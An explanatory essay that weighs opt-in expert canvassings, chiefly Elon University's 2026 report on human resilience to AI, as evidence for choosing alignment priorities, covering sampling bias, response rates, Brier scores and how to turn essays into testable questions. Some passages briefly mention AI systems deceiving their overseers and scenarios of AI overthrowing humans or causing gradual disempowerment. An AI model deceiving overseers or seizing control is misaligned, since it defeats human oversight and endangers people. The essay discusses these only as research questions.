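# How much weight opt-in expert canvassings deserve as evidence about AI futures

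## What an expert canvassing is and how it differs from other ways of asking experts

An opt-in expert canvassing is a questionnaire that researchers send to a broad list of people with some knowledge of a subject, who choose whether to answer. The researchers publish the replies, usually as a few percentages followed by many pages of written comments, and do not claim that the respondents represent experts in general. Elon University in North Carolina runs the best-known series, which it produced jointly with the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, until 2023. The series first covered the internet and now deals mainly with artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society.

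The latest is *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, by Anderson and Rainie (2026). Janna Anderson is a professor of communications at Elon, and Lee Rainie directs the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Their report, published in April 2026, gathers written and multiple-choice answers from 386 people about how well humans will cope as AI takes a larger part in daily life. The answers were collected between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Anderson and Rainie write that the contributors worried most about a loss of human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions and control their own lives. In the news release, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *New Report* (2026), Anderson said the central risk was "not a single catastrophic AI event" but "a cumulative reallocation of human agency" that people would find increasingly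 hard to contest or even see. Tracey Follows, a futures consultant who wrote one of the essays, made a similar point when introducing an interview with Rainie on her podcast, in The Future of You's *Human Resilience in the AI Age*. She suggested that people may slowly hand themselves over to AI rather than AI suddenly taking over.

Anderson and Rainie describe their exercise as "a non-scientific canvassing (based on a nonrandom sample)", and the method page, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, has the same caveat. The caveat describes how people came to answer rather than any carelessness in the work, and it means that the report's percentages apply only to those who answered. The word "canvassing" is also a warning. In Pew Research Center's *Net Threats* (2014), an earlier report in the series, the researchers explained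 that they used the word because the study was not a representative, randomised survey. They have not kept to it strictly, as the summary on the Imagining the Digital Future Center's website calls the 2026 exercise a "survey".

Suppose a reader of the report works in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control, and must decide where to put the next few years of effort. One option is work against a sudden catastrophe, such as methods for detecting whether a very capable system is deceiving its overseers. The other is work against a gradual loss of control, such as ways for people to challenge automated decisions, or ways for officials to stay competent enough to overrule the systems they rely on. Anderson's sentence looks like advice on this choice from several hundred experts. How much it should influence the decision depends on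 whether the canvassing would have produced much the same message if sudden catastrophe were the greater danger. If so, the message is weak evidence about which danger is greater, however many people contributed to it.

### How the series began and what it is for

The series grew out of an interest in old predictions. In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published *Forecasting the Telephone*, a study of what people once expected the telephone to do to American life. Rainie, who then led Pew's internet research, suggested that Elon do the same for the internet. According to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*, Pew provided more than $30,000 in 2003, and Anderson, with help from 65 students, logged over 4,200 predictions that about 1,000 people had made in public media between 1990 and 1995.

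The next step was to ask for new predictions. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* (2008) justifies this on the grounds that technologists had been "so thoughtful in the early 1990s" that they would probably be just as insightful about the years ahead. This argument relies on the quality of people's remarks and cites no count of how many of the old predictions had come true.

For the first round, in September 2004, Pew emailed a 24-question form to a list of technology experts and social analysts and asked them to forward it to colleagues and friends with interesting views (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005, *The Future of the Internet*). By 1 November, 1,286 people had answered. Princeton Survey Research Associates, a professional polling firm, conducted the survey but could not calculate a margin of error, and Fox and colleagues wrote that the results applied only to the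 respondents. The organisers added invitations through Facebook in the third round and Twitter in the fourth, and in 2026 they still encouraged people to pass the link on.

According to the staff page of the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Rainie first funded the work from Pew, then co-led and published it. The partnership between Pew and Elon University produced 49 reports between 2004 and 2023. Rainie then moved to Elon to direct the centre. The university announced the centre under its present name in February 2024 and now funds and runs it alone.

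Pew's name on those 49 reports can mislead, because Pew is known for polls of randomly chosen Americans and the canvassings never used random samples. The last joint report, Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (2023), describes its sample as "nonscientific, nonrandom, opt-in", which would fit the 2026 report equally well. The partnership was therefore never a reason to credit the older reports with the accuracy of Pew's polls, and readers have no reason to trust the newer ones less because it ended.

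Elon University's *Future of Digital Life Canvassings* counts the autumn 2023 round of questions as the 17th, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center lists only two expert reports after that, each from its own round, which makes the 2026 round about the 19th. The Center calls the 2026 exercise the "52nd canvassing" on its method page, but 52 is the number of reports, and one round has often produced several. The round behind the 2014 reports produced seven public ones.

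Many of the same people also take part in more than one canvassing. About half of those invited in 2026 were already in the organisers' database from previous studies. The worry about agency had already appeared in the summer 2022 round, covered in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, where 56% of respondents expected that by 2035 AI systems would not be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation in Denmark, and the futurist Barry Chudakov wrote for both that report and the 2026 one, so a decision-maker who reads both is hearing the worry partly from the same people.

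Anderson and Rainie have been consistent about the purpose of the series. They describe the centre's mission as finding and sharing "a diverse range of opinions and ideas" about digital change. In 2008 they explained that they wrote the scenarios to provoke a reaction and packed several ideas into each, and they called the written replies the most interesting product of the survey. Anderson and Rainie (2010) went further in *The Future of the Internet*, where respondents had to choose between pairs of opposite scenarios for 2020. The organisers warned them in the questionnaire that they would probably struggle with most of the choices, and hoped that the struggle would make them write.

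A statement from the first round shows the drawback of this approach. Elon University's background page describes the 2004 questions as deliberately many-layered. One statement was that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and that this would raise trust in society. Someone who expected larger networks but less trust had no good answer to choose. According to Fox and colleagues, 27% of respondents challenged the statement instead of agreeing or disagreeing, the highest share for any of the fourteen predictions on the form. The question is a poor measure of opinion but a rather good way to start an argument, which was the aim.

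The open format can also produce answers its designers did not expect. Rainie told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that he and Anderson had written the 2026 questions with individual resilience in mind, but that the respondents insisted on institutions instead. This is slightly less surprising than it sounds, because the essay prompt did ask about "human and systems resilience". Still, a questionnaire with only tick boxes would have given respondents little room to change the focus.

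The difficulty is that the centre hopes its reports will inform policy as well as provide breadth. Its news release opens with a "vast majority" of experts and the figure that 82% expect AI to have a significantly larger role within ten years. The caveat comes at the end, where a reader in a hurry may miss it.

### Four ways of asking experts

Other methods give up some of that breadth for other advantages. An expert survey goes to a defined list, such as every author at certain conferences, so the organisers know how many people did not answer. In structured elicitation, a facilitator leads a chosen group through a set procedure for giving numerical judgments and combining them. In Delphi, the classic case, members answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities on questions whose answers will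 later be known, and the organisers score the forecasts. A forecasting panel puts such questions to the same group repeatedly over months or years, so anyone can track the group's accuracy.

| Method | Who answers | Form of the answers | Do respondents interact? | Does anyone score them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | Whoever chooses to, from a broad list of invited people and sometimes their contacts | Tick-box opinions and free essays | No | No |
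| Expert survey | Those who reply from a defined list | Fixed questions, often asking for probabilities or dates | No | Rarely |
| Structured elicitation | A small group that the organisers choose | Numbers, often with ranges and reasons | Yes, in most procedures, under set rules | Sometimes, on test questions with known answers |
| Forecasting tournament or panel | Volunteers or recruits, sometimes with proven records | Probabilities that people can update | Often, in teams or through comments | Yes, once events settle the questions |

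These methods can overlap. A forecasting panel, for example, may include a Delphi-style exchange of reasons. But the table shows what each method usually produces, and the differences are easiest to see when all four are applied to the same subject. On the gradual loss of human control, the 2026 canvassing invited people to write about how societies might "embrace, resist and/or struggle with such transformative change". An expert survey might ask every author at a large machine-learning conference for the probability that, by 2050, people will be unable to reverse important decisions made by AI. A structured elicitation might have a dozen specialists in public administration estimate what share of welfare decisions will get no human review in 2035, compare their reasons and estimate again. A tournament would need a question such as whether, by the end of 2029, any G20 country will allow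 a public agency to refuse a welfare claim with no human able to reverse the refusal.

The later questions in that list are much easier to check, but they cover much less of what worried the essayists. A country could keep a right to human appeal in law while the officials who hear appeals approve whatever the software recommends. The tournament question would then resolve as "no" while the drift continued. A canvassing is therefore useful when nobody yet knows which questions to ask, but it gives the decision-maker little help in judging how likely any of the answers are.

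### Terms for samples and for forecasts

In a probability sample, every member of a population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* describes one example, a panel of randomly selected American adults, of whom 5,110 answered a questionnaire in the autumn of 2024. The pollster Gary Langer, in an Undark article (2024), compares the method to dipping a ladle into a well-stirred pot of minestrone. Because the chances of selection are known, a pollster can calculate a margin of error. In a non-probability sample, as when someone fills in a form because a friend forwarded the link, those chances are unknown, so no formula gives the likely error.

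The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw the people they ask. For two of the six online samples in a Pew Research Center comparison, it was a list of residential addresses. For an expert survey it may be a conference's list of authors, and for Elon it is a database the organisers built. The response rate is the share of the people asked who answer, so 300 replies from 1,000 invitations is a rate of 30%. When invitees can forward the link, nobody knows exactly how many people had the chance to reply, so the rate is only approximate.

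Even with a good sampling frame, results can be distorted when the people who answer differ from those who do not, which is called a selection effect. Suppose a third of a field is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to reply. Half of the replies will then come from worried people, and sending more invitations will not change that.

"Opt-in" also describes the many commercial polls that recruit members of the public online and reward them for taking part. The Pew Research Center (2026) counts bogus respondents, who rush through the questions to collect the reward, among the most urgent problems of such polls. For Elon's canvassings, the selection effect is a serious concern, but this kind of fraud is probably a minor one, because the organisers write mostly to people they have identified and many of those people sign their essays.

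In forecasting, resolution means settling a question by a rule fixed in advance. For example, the reading of Heathrow's rain gauge resolves the question "Will it rain at Heathrow tomorrow?" Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. But a calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

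The Brier score takes account of both faults. For a single forecast it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles these figures.) Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

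Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the 2026 canvassing because the 82% in its headline is a share of people, not a probability. Each of those people might have been barely convinced or entirely sure. The organisers also didn't set a rule for deciding, ten years later, whether the role of AI had become "significantly larger".

Someone choosing between the two kinds of alignment work can start with the claim, separating the answers respondents ticked from the conclusions Anderson and Rainie drew from the essays. The next step is to look at who answered and what the organisers asked them, because a prompt about coping with change in daily life may bring out gradual dangers more readily than sudden ones. After that comes the record of earlier rounds, where the series' own review, by the Imagining the Internet Center (2020), looked at eight trends that the organisers picked themselves. Structured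 elicitation and forecasting tournaments show what better evidence would look like and how much of it exists on AI. The decision-maker can then put a number on the report's weight and ask whether it is large enough to change the plan.

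## Working out what a report claims and what its essays offer

People cite canvassings to support five kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. The worry in the 2026 report about human agency can illustrate all five.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the respondents think | Most people who answered fear a loss of agency | A question that asks about it, the share giving each answer and the number who answered |
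| What experts in general think | Most AI experts fear a loss of agency | A definition of "expert", a list of people who meet it, and grounds for thinking that those who did not reply would have answered similarly |
| What will happen | People will have less control over their lives by 2035 | A statement precise enough to check, and either a good forecasting record or strong independent reasons |
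| What should be done | Governments should guarantee a right to contest automated decisions | Evidence that the danger is real and that the measure would reduce it at an acceptable cost, plus a view about what matters |
| Which mechanisms deserve thought | Officials who rely on AI may lose the skill to check it | One clear account whose steps a reader can examine |

An opt-in canvassing can show what its respondents think about the questions they were asked, and it is a good source of mechanisms. It gives only indirect support to claims about experts in general, about the future or about policy. But a small change in wording can turn one kind of claim into another. Anderson and Rainie wrote that a vast majority of their respondents said humans needed to build a "resilience infrastructure", by which they mean laws, institutions and education that would help people cope with AI. The Center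 Square, a news service, opened its April 2026 story on the report by stating that such infrastructure "is needed", and attributed this to the report. Leaving out the respondents turned a claim about their opinion into a claim about policy.

The technology site eWeek made a different mistake with the previous year's canvassing. It reported that the experts "expressed some optimism" because 61% expected AI to bring deep or even revolutionary change in human capacities. The question was about the size of the change, not whether it would be good, so the 61% includes people who expect deep harm.

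### What the 2026 headline rests on

The simplest way to check a headline is to look for the question behind it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center published the answers to five closed (fixed-option) questions. One was whether respondents had used language models to help them answer. The other four appear below, beside Anderson and Rainie's versions from their executive summary.

| Question | Published answers | Executive summary |
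|---|---|---|
| When will AI play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems? | Within 10 years 82%; in 10 to 20 years 13%; after the mid-2040s 1%; only modest change by 2045 3%; never 1%; not sure 1% | 82% within 10 years; 13% in 20 to 30 years |
| By then, how much of human activity and decisions will AI influence, guide or control? | Nearly all 19%; most 37%; about half 24%; some 17%; very little 1%; not sure 2% | 56% nearly all or most |
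| How satisfied will most people be with that? | Mostly satisfied 3%; more satisfied than not 28%; equal 33%; more dissatisfied than not 26%; mostly dissatisfied 6%; not sure 4% | 33% more satisfied; 31% more dissatisfied; 33% equal |
| How resilient will most people be in adjusting? | Very 10%; somewhat 43%; a little 36%; not at all 9%; not sure 1% | 45% a little or not at all; "about half" somewhat or very |

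All four questions ask for predictions. None asks whether anyone should build a resilience infrastructure, whether institutions should act before individuals do, or which danger from AI is greatest. The headline and the statement that respondents worried most about losing agency must therefore come from the essays.

The organisers asked one more closed question, about how many digitally connected people would master each of eight "dimensions" of resilience. One of these, "digital boundaries and autonomy", was the closest the form came to a question about agency. The Center left out the answers on the grounds that the essays had not addressed those dimensions. This is an odd reason to withhold the figures, because if they are not in the essays, readers cannot get them elsewhere.

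The essays come from a smaller group than the headline suggests. Of the 386 participants, about 330 to 360 answered each closed question. The open question drew written replies from 249 people according to the Center's method page, and 251 according to the report's summary. Just over 200 of these replies dealt directly with the prompt, and more than 160 were detailed essays. Even if all 251 writers had called for a resilience infrastructure, they would make up only 65% of the 386 participants, and the writers of the roughly 160 detailed essays would make up 41%. "The vast majority of expert respondents" can therefore be true only if it refers to the people who wrote replies, and the Center has not published how many of them called for such an infrastructure. In the list of its publications in *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center writes only "the majority".

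Some of the discrepancies in the table are probably slips. The summary places the 13% who chose "10 to 20 years" a decade later than their answer, and it gives satisfaction a two-point lead when dissatisfaction led by one point. Neither discrepancy matters much, but both are good reasons to quote the topline (the published list of questions and percentages) instead of the summary. The choice of emphasis matters more. Under the label "resilience worries", Anderson and Rainie lead with the 45% who expected little or no resilience, although 53% gave one of the two more hopeful answers.

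### Could anyone settle the 82%?

The 82% figure at least comes from a real question, but the forecast is almost impossible to resolve without a rule for what counts as "significantly larger". Respondents were told to think about the part AI already plays in some fifteen areas, including banking, policing, farming and social networks. If by 2036 AI writes nearly all software but has changed little in the courts, judges could disagree about whether the forecast was correct. In practice most would call it correct, because some area will always show large growth. The question about how much of life AI will influence has the further problem that each person answered for the date they had chosen earlier, so the 56% mixes forecasts for the early 2030s with forecasts for the 2040s.

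Even a fair resolution would not help someone choose between two kinds of alignment work. The 82% is equally compatible with a world drifting towards a gradual loss of control and a world a few months away from a sudden catastrophe, because AI would play a much larger role in both.

Some respondents make sharper predictions in their essays. In a sampler in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035*, one contributor to the 2025 canvassing predicted that the first multi-trillion-dollar corporation would employ no humans except the executives and board required by law. Company accounts could show whether this was true. Taken literally, the prediction was already false, because Apple passed two trillion dollars in 2020 with a large human workforce. The contributor presumably meant that some such company would exist by 2035. Reworded that way and given a minimum valuation, the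 prediction would make a decent forecasting question.

### Ticked answers and essays in the 2025 canvassing

A report's essays can differ sharply in emphasis from its survey answers, as they did in the previous year's canvassing. In *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) asked whether AI would change "the essence of being human" for better or worse over the next decade. Half of the respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 23% expected mostly worse, 16% mostly better and 6% little or no change, while 5% did not know. Yet Anderson and Rainie report that an "overwhelming majority" of those who wrote essays focused on potential problems, although many also expressed some hope.

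The worry reached more readers than the balanced answer. Elon University's news release, *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025), put the worry in its title and the 50% figure further down. The summary in the Benton Institute's *Being Human in 2035*, written for people who follow communications policy, relays the worried essays and omits the closed question.

The same group may have looked evenly divided in its closed answers but worried in its essays because worried people were more likely to write. The published numbers limit how much this can explain. According to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The methodology for this report*, 301 people took part, about 250 to 260 answered each closed question, and 191 wrote essays. At those response rates, roughly 59 people ticked "mostly worse". If all of them wrote, they produced 31% of the essays. If the roughly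 46 people who skipped the question all wrote worried essays too, the share rises to 55%, which is still not an overwhelming majority. Many of the essays about problems must therefore have come from people who ticked one of the other answers, most likely "better and worse in fairly equal measure".

That is consistent, because someone who expects large benefits and equally large harms may well write 800 words about the harms. The benefits seem likely to arrive without help, while advice could make a difference to the harms. An essay about a problem is poor evidence that its writer expects things to go badly overall. The wording of the prompt may also have encouraged people to write about harms, and some may have chosen the middle option because they were unsure.

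The gap also narrows when the closed questions become more specific. Respondents rated the effect they expected AI to have on twelve human traits, and for nine of them more people expected harm than benefit. For the capacity to think deeply, 50% expected more negative change than positive and 21% the reverse. More people expected benefit for the other three, including curiosity and the capacity to learn, where 42% expected mostly positive change and 29% mostly negative. Essays that raised concerns about deep thinking or empathy therefore matched the closed answers on those traits. The overall question let people weigh these losses against gains elsewhere.

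One of the twelve traits was individual agency, which the form defined as "the ability to act independently in the world". Of all the published figures in the two canvassings, the results for this trait come closest to a vote on the decision-maker's question. The largest group, though still a minority at 44%, expected more negative than positive change. Another 29% expected the opposite, 16% an even balance, and 8% little or no change, while 3% did not know. Respondents did not need special knowledge to reach the negative view, since American adults also leaned negative on all twelve traits when the Center asked them in July 2025.

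The organisers know which respondents wrote essays and which answers they ticked, so they could publish a table comparing the closed answers of writers and non-writers. This would show how much of the difference between the essays and the closed answers comes from who chose to write. Until they do, it is safest to quote the closed answer and the essays side by side, without treating either as a summary of the other.

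### Judging an argument by its reasons

The essays are more useful when a reader doesn't treat them as votes. A reader can take an essay as testimony, believing a statement because of who made it, or as an argument, believing it because of the reasons given, and the two need different checks. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates this with two pairs of speakers. A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and the listener sensibly gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the teenager's 10%. Then two other people make surprising claims about physics, one with a detailed explanation and references, the other with a weak argument that relies on leaps of faith. In this second case, the listener can judge the explanations.

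The title borrows a term from probability theory. An argument "screens off" the authority of its author from the truth of the conclusion if, once someone knows the argument, learning who made it changes nothing:

P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument)

An essay from an opt-in canvassing can be valuable even though the sample is not. If its reasoning is sound, it doesn't matter that the writer chose to reply or that hundreds of others ignored the invitation. This is strictly true only if the reader can check every step.

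A count of themes, such as the number of essays about agency, depends on whom the organisers invited, who replied, what the prompt brought to mind and how the editors sorted the essays. The first chapter of the 2026 report, reproduced in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, has 32 essays under the heading of human agency. One is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, who argues that AI, used well, will increase people's agency. Another is by Mikhail Samin, co-founder of an AI governance institute, who expects that people will "stop existing". Counting all 32 essays as predictions of a gradual loss of agency would misclassify both.

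Judging essays by their arguments has a limit, because clever arguments can be hard to refute and still be wrong. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, and adds that sensible people often decline to act on such arguments. He has never heard a coherent case against the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation, but he has never met anyone who fully accepts it either. Readers of the canvassing face a milder version of this problem. Many contributors are professional writers and speakers, and a well-written paragraph about the decline of human judgment can persuade without containing any facts that readers can check. The writer's knowledge and record therefore still matter when readers cannot test a step in the argument.

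Both situations can arise within one short essay. David Scott Krueger is a professor who studies AI safety at the Mila laboratory in Montreal. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) predicts that AI will surpass humans across the board in roughly five years and says extinction could be more likely than not. He leaves the arguments for these figures to longer works that his three-paragraph essay cites, so a reader who stops at the essay has only his testimony for them. But he also objects that the canvassing's questions seem to assume that humans will continue to exist. Anyone can check that by reading the questions, and he is largely right.

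### Turning essays into mechanisms

The decision-maker needs to find ideas in a 376-page document without just collecting the passages that already seem convincing. It helps to read a few whole essays from each chapter, chosen at random, before the executive summary. Anderson and Rainie picked the summary's quotations to illustrate their themes, so a reader who starts there will mostly find those themes again.

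The next task is to rewrite each essay as a chain of causes, one step to a line, without the rhetoric. The innovation professor Alf Rehn, for instance, describes office workers who let AI do more and more of their writing until their job consists of clicking "approve". His argument comes to roughly this:

1. People let AI draft emails, then reports, then the reasons for decisions.
2. They practise these tasks less and lose the skill.
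3. They can no longer judge the drafts, so they approve them by default.
4. Work keeps flowing, so managers see no problem and nobody intervenes.
5. The system now makes the decisions, although a person signs each one.

Readers need no specialist knowledge to believe the first step of the argument. The second depends on how much people still do for themselves, which is why Rehn recommends "craft zones", where people work without automation. The fourth is the most interesting, because it explains why the usual corrections might fail. The argument lacks a reason why the loss would be permanent. An organisation that discovered the problem could retrain its staff, at some cost. That missing step matters more than the other five to someone worried about humanity's long-term control over AI.

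Another essay may supply part of it. An anonymous American computer scientist argues that as AI becomes more competent in one area after another, people will trust it over other people, and that each person will keep making the "myopic choice" to rely on it even if the result is bad for everyone. This is a collective action problem, because relying on AI makes sense for each individual. A firm that retrained its staff to work without AI, for example, would bear a cost that its competitors avoided. Together, the two essays describe one longer mechanism, which the reader should record only once, even if ten more essayists make the same argument.

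The reader should then look for the best opposing essay and identify where the two disagree. Weiss-Blatt compares AI with the printing press, electricity, cars and the internet, each of which caused alarm and harm before new rules and habits reduced the damage. She thinks AI will give many people access to expertise that used to be scarce, provided they learn to verify what it produces and know when to demand human review. Rehn argues in the second and third steps that people will lose these abilities. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether people who use AI every day keep the ability to check it, which is a question researchers can study.

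Mechanisms that only a few people mention belong on the list too. A small share in an opt-in canvassing may mean that few people in the field hold a view, or only that few of those who hold it were invited or replied. Human extinction, for example, is a minority theme in the 2026 essays, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of it happening within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has given a figure of 10% to 20%. These estimates from a few prominent people don't show that the danger is real, but they do show that it would be a mistake to drop the view because few essayists raised it.

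The essays on extinction also complicate the choice between sudden and gradual danger. Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, notes that current methods for making AI follow its users' wishes do not always work. He thinks they will probably still be unreliable when AI is involved in every important decision, and describes three ways this could end. AI systems might overthrow humans suddenly. Humans might lose control without noticing and dwindle in number over a generation. Some companies and governments might instead keep control of their own systems but fail to protect people from pollution and war caused by others. Krueger likewise thinks extinction could come quickly or through gradual disempowerment.

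If they are right, the two dangers share a cause, and research on whether a system can be trusted would help against both. Anderson's contrast between the dangers would then be a poor guide to where effort should go, even if it describes most of the essays accurately. Although only two people raised this possibility, it is more useful to the decision-maker than another fifty essays on agency would be.

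### From an essay to questions that events can settle

A mechanism becomes more useful still when part of it can turn out wrong. The reader can take one step in the chain and ask what someone would observe if it were true, then fix a date, a threshold and a source that will decide the matter. Rehn's essay might yield these three questions:

- **Approval by default.** Suppose that between 2027 and 2029 a national audit office in a G20 country publishes a test in which auditors planted errors among an AI system's recommendations. In the first such test, will officials have approved more than half of the errors? (If no office publishes one, the question is void.)
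- **Loss of skill.** By 31 December 2029, will the national medical regulator of any G20 country require doctors to do some of their work without AI in order to keep their skills?
- **Dependence.** By 31 December 2029, will an official inquiry in any G20 country find that a public agency stopped making decisions for at least three days because its AI system failed and staff could not do the work by hand?

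The audit question is the best of these, because planted errors would reveal a failure even if output stayed steady and ordinary statistics looked fine, as Rehn's mechanism implies they would. The question about doctors is weaker, since a regulator might act on a mistaken fear or ignore a real decline. The one about agencies measures dependence fairly directly, but the inquiry would have to distinguish an AI failure from an ordinary computer fault. None of the three shows whether a loss of control would be permanent.

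Asking instead whether any study will find that people who use AI lose skills would be a poor test of Rehn's claim. So many researchers work on AI that at least one study almost certainly will find this, whether or not Rehn is right. Before using any question on the list, the decision-maker should write down how likely a "yes" is if the mechanism is real and how likely it is if not. If the two numbers are close, the decision-maker will learn very little from the answer.

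The Center's surveys of the American public could also settle some questions. If the Center repeats its 2025 question about agency in a 2030 survey, anyone can check whether more people expect harm. But that would measure how people feel about their agency, and Rehn warns that they may lose it without feeling the loss.

### What breadth adds

A canvassing's great advantage as a source of ideas is the number and variety of people who reply. The writers in the chapter on agency include a pastoral counsellor, a documentary filmmaker, a virtual reality pioneer and a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission. A panel of a dozen AI researchers would be unlikely to cover the same ground. Some simple arithmetic shows the size of the effect. If a mechanism would occur to a fraction *p* of the people asked, and they think independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people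 mentions it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one person in a hundred would think of an idea, a panel of 12 has an 11% chance of including someone who raises it, while a canvassing with 250 written answers has a 92% chance. If one person in ten would think of it, the small panel already has a 72% chance, so a large canvassing helps mostly by finding rare ideas. This is another reason to keep minority views, since a reader who keeps only the popular themes discards most of what the extra 238 people contributed.

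The same arithmetic shows the limits of this advantage. Contributors who read the same books and attend the same conferences do not think independently, so 250 of them may search no more widely than a much smaller group of people who do. They also do not question one another, so a weak step that a colleague would have challenged in a meeting goes into print, and the reader has to find it. If an idea would occur only to people who were not invited, such as benefit officers who already work beside an automated system, then *p* is zero for those who were, and a larger *n* makes no difference.

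## Checking who answered

A varied group of contributors is useful for collecting ideas, but readers need to know how the group was formed to interpret a percentage. For the 2026 canvassing, the organisers drew up a list and invited more than 4,000 people, some of whom may have passed the link on. Only 386 people answered, fewer wrote essays, and Anderson and Rainie quoted only some of those essays in their summary. At each stage, the opinions can become less representative of the people on the original list.

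### From the list to the summary

People not on the invitation list can answer only if someone forwards them the link, so the list limits which views can appear. The Imagining the Digital Future Center added 2,000 people to it in the second half of 2025, and invited AI executives, researchers and critics, as well as scholars of resilience and related subjects such as psychology, ethics and law. People who study resilience are likely to think that society needs more of it. They may be right, and they probably know more about how people cope with change than most engineers do. But a list with many of them on it could well have produced a call for "resilience infrastructure" regardless of which danger from AI was greater.

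The organisers also looked for names in AI advisory boards, internet standards bodies and United Nations forums. They have not published how many people came from each source, or how many of them build or test AI systems. For the last two joint canvassings, however, the Pew Research Center did publish what respondents gave as their main area of interest:

| Main area of interest | Summer 2022 | Early 2023 |
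|---|---|---|
| Professors and teachers | 37% | 37% |
| Futurists and consultants | 15% | 18% |
| Research scientists | 15% | 15.5% |
| Advocates and activist users | 9% | 7% |
| Technology developers and administrators | 7% | 6.5% |
| Entrepreneurs and business leaders | 5% | 5% |
| Pioneers of the internet or online tools | 4% | 4% |
| Other | 8% | 7% |

In 2022, about 24 respondents (7%) were developers or administrators, and futurists and consultants outnumbered them two to one. By early 2023 the ratio was nearly three to one. This could affect answers to a question such as whether AI will soon play a much larger role in life, since futurists are paid partly to describe large changes ahead.

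The Center published no such breakdown for 2025 or 2026, but it printed a short description of each named essayist. Of the 32 contributors to the 2026 chapter on agency, six are futurists or run foresight firms, which is close to the earlier shares. Only one description, Nisan Stiennon's, mentions a job at a leading AI developer, and he had already left that job.

Replying also takes time, as Anderson and Rainie suggested in 2025 that contributors write an essay of 500 to 1,000 words in the style of a newspaper op-ed. A consultant or author who writes one gets some publicity, because the report prints contributors' names, job titles and sometimes their books. An engineer at an AI company gets much less out of it and may need an employer's permission. People who have no strong view, or who think the subject is overblown, can ignore the invitation.

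Some of the essays were not entirely the work of the people who signed them. Of the 197 essayists in 2026 who said whether they had used a language model, 19% said they had used one somewhat and 7% said it had made a significant difference to their answer. Anderson and Rainie also asked language models to suggest broad themes and ways of organising the essays, but made the final choices themselves. Out of every hundred people invited, about ten answered a question, six wrote something and four wrote a detailed essay. The chapter on agency contains fewer than one essay for every hundred invitations.

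### Why the counts do not give a response rate

The organisers have published how many people they invited and how many answered in each recent round.

| Canvassing | Invited directly | Answered at least one question | Replies per 100 invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | More than 10,000 | 540 | About 5 |
| Early 2023 | More than 10,000 | 305 | About 3 |
| 2025 | More than 2,000 | 301 | About 15 |
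| 2026 | More than 4,000 | 386 | About 10 |

The last column may not be a true response rate, because the 386 respondents may include people who received the link from a friend. If 50 of them did, only 336 of the original 4,000 replied, or about 8%. Nobody knows how many others received a forwarded link and ignored it. Some of the organisers' emails presumably went to dead addresses, so the rate among people who actually received one would be higher. The organisers think forwarding had a small effect, but people tend to forward links to others who share their interests, so it probably adds more of the views already present.

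A higher ratio of replies to invitations doesn't necessarily mean a better sample either. The 2025 canvassing had almost as many replies as the one in early 2023, from about a fifth as many invitations. The organisers could have raised the ratio in the same way, without gaining any new opinions, by no longer inviting people who never reply. The earlier lists were also broader. Pew described the people invited in 2022 and early 2023 as "experts and members of the interested public", but called all the respondents "these experts" when it reported the results.

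The published figures allow a direct comparison between the people invited and the people who answered only by location, and the result is reassuring. In 2025, 38% of those invited lived outside North America, as did about 37% of the respondents who gave a location. But where people live is probably a poor guide to what they think about AI. The organisers would learn more by comparing the two groups' occupations, which they could do from their own database.

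### How far off a percentage could be

Simple algebra shows how much harm non-response can do. Let *f* be the share of the list who answered, *A* the average answer among them, and *B* the average that the others would have given. The average for the whole list is *fA* + (1 − *f*)*B*, so the error from using *A* alone is

*A* − [*fA* + (1 − *f*)*B*] = (1 − *f*)(*A* − *B*)

If all 386 of the 2026 replies had come from a list of exactly 4,000, *f* would be 0.0965 and 1 − *f* about 0.90, so the error would be about nine-tenths of any difference between those who answered and those who did not. If 60% of respondents held an opinion but only 40% of the others did, the true figure for the list would be 42%, and the published one would be 18 points too high.

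The same formula can test the 2025 result on individual agency, where pessimists led optimists by 44% to 29%. With 301 replies from about 2,000 invitations, that 15-point lead would disappear if optimists led by three points among those who did not reply. They may not have, but nothing in the canvassing rules it out.

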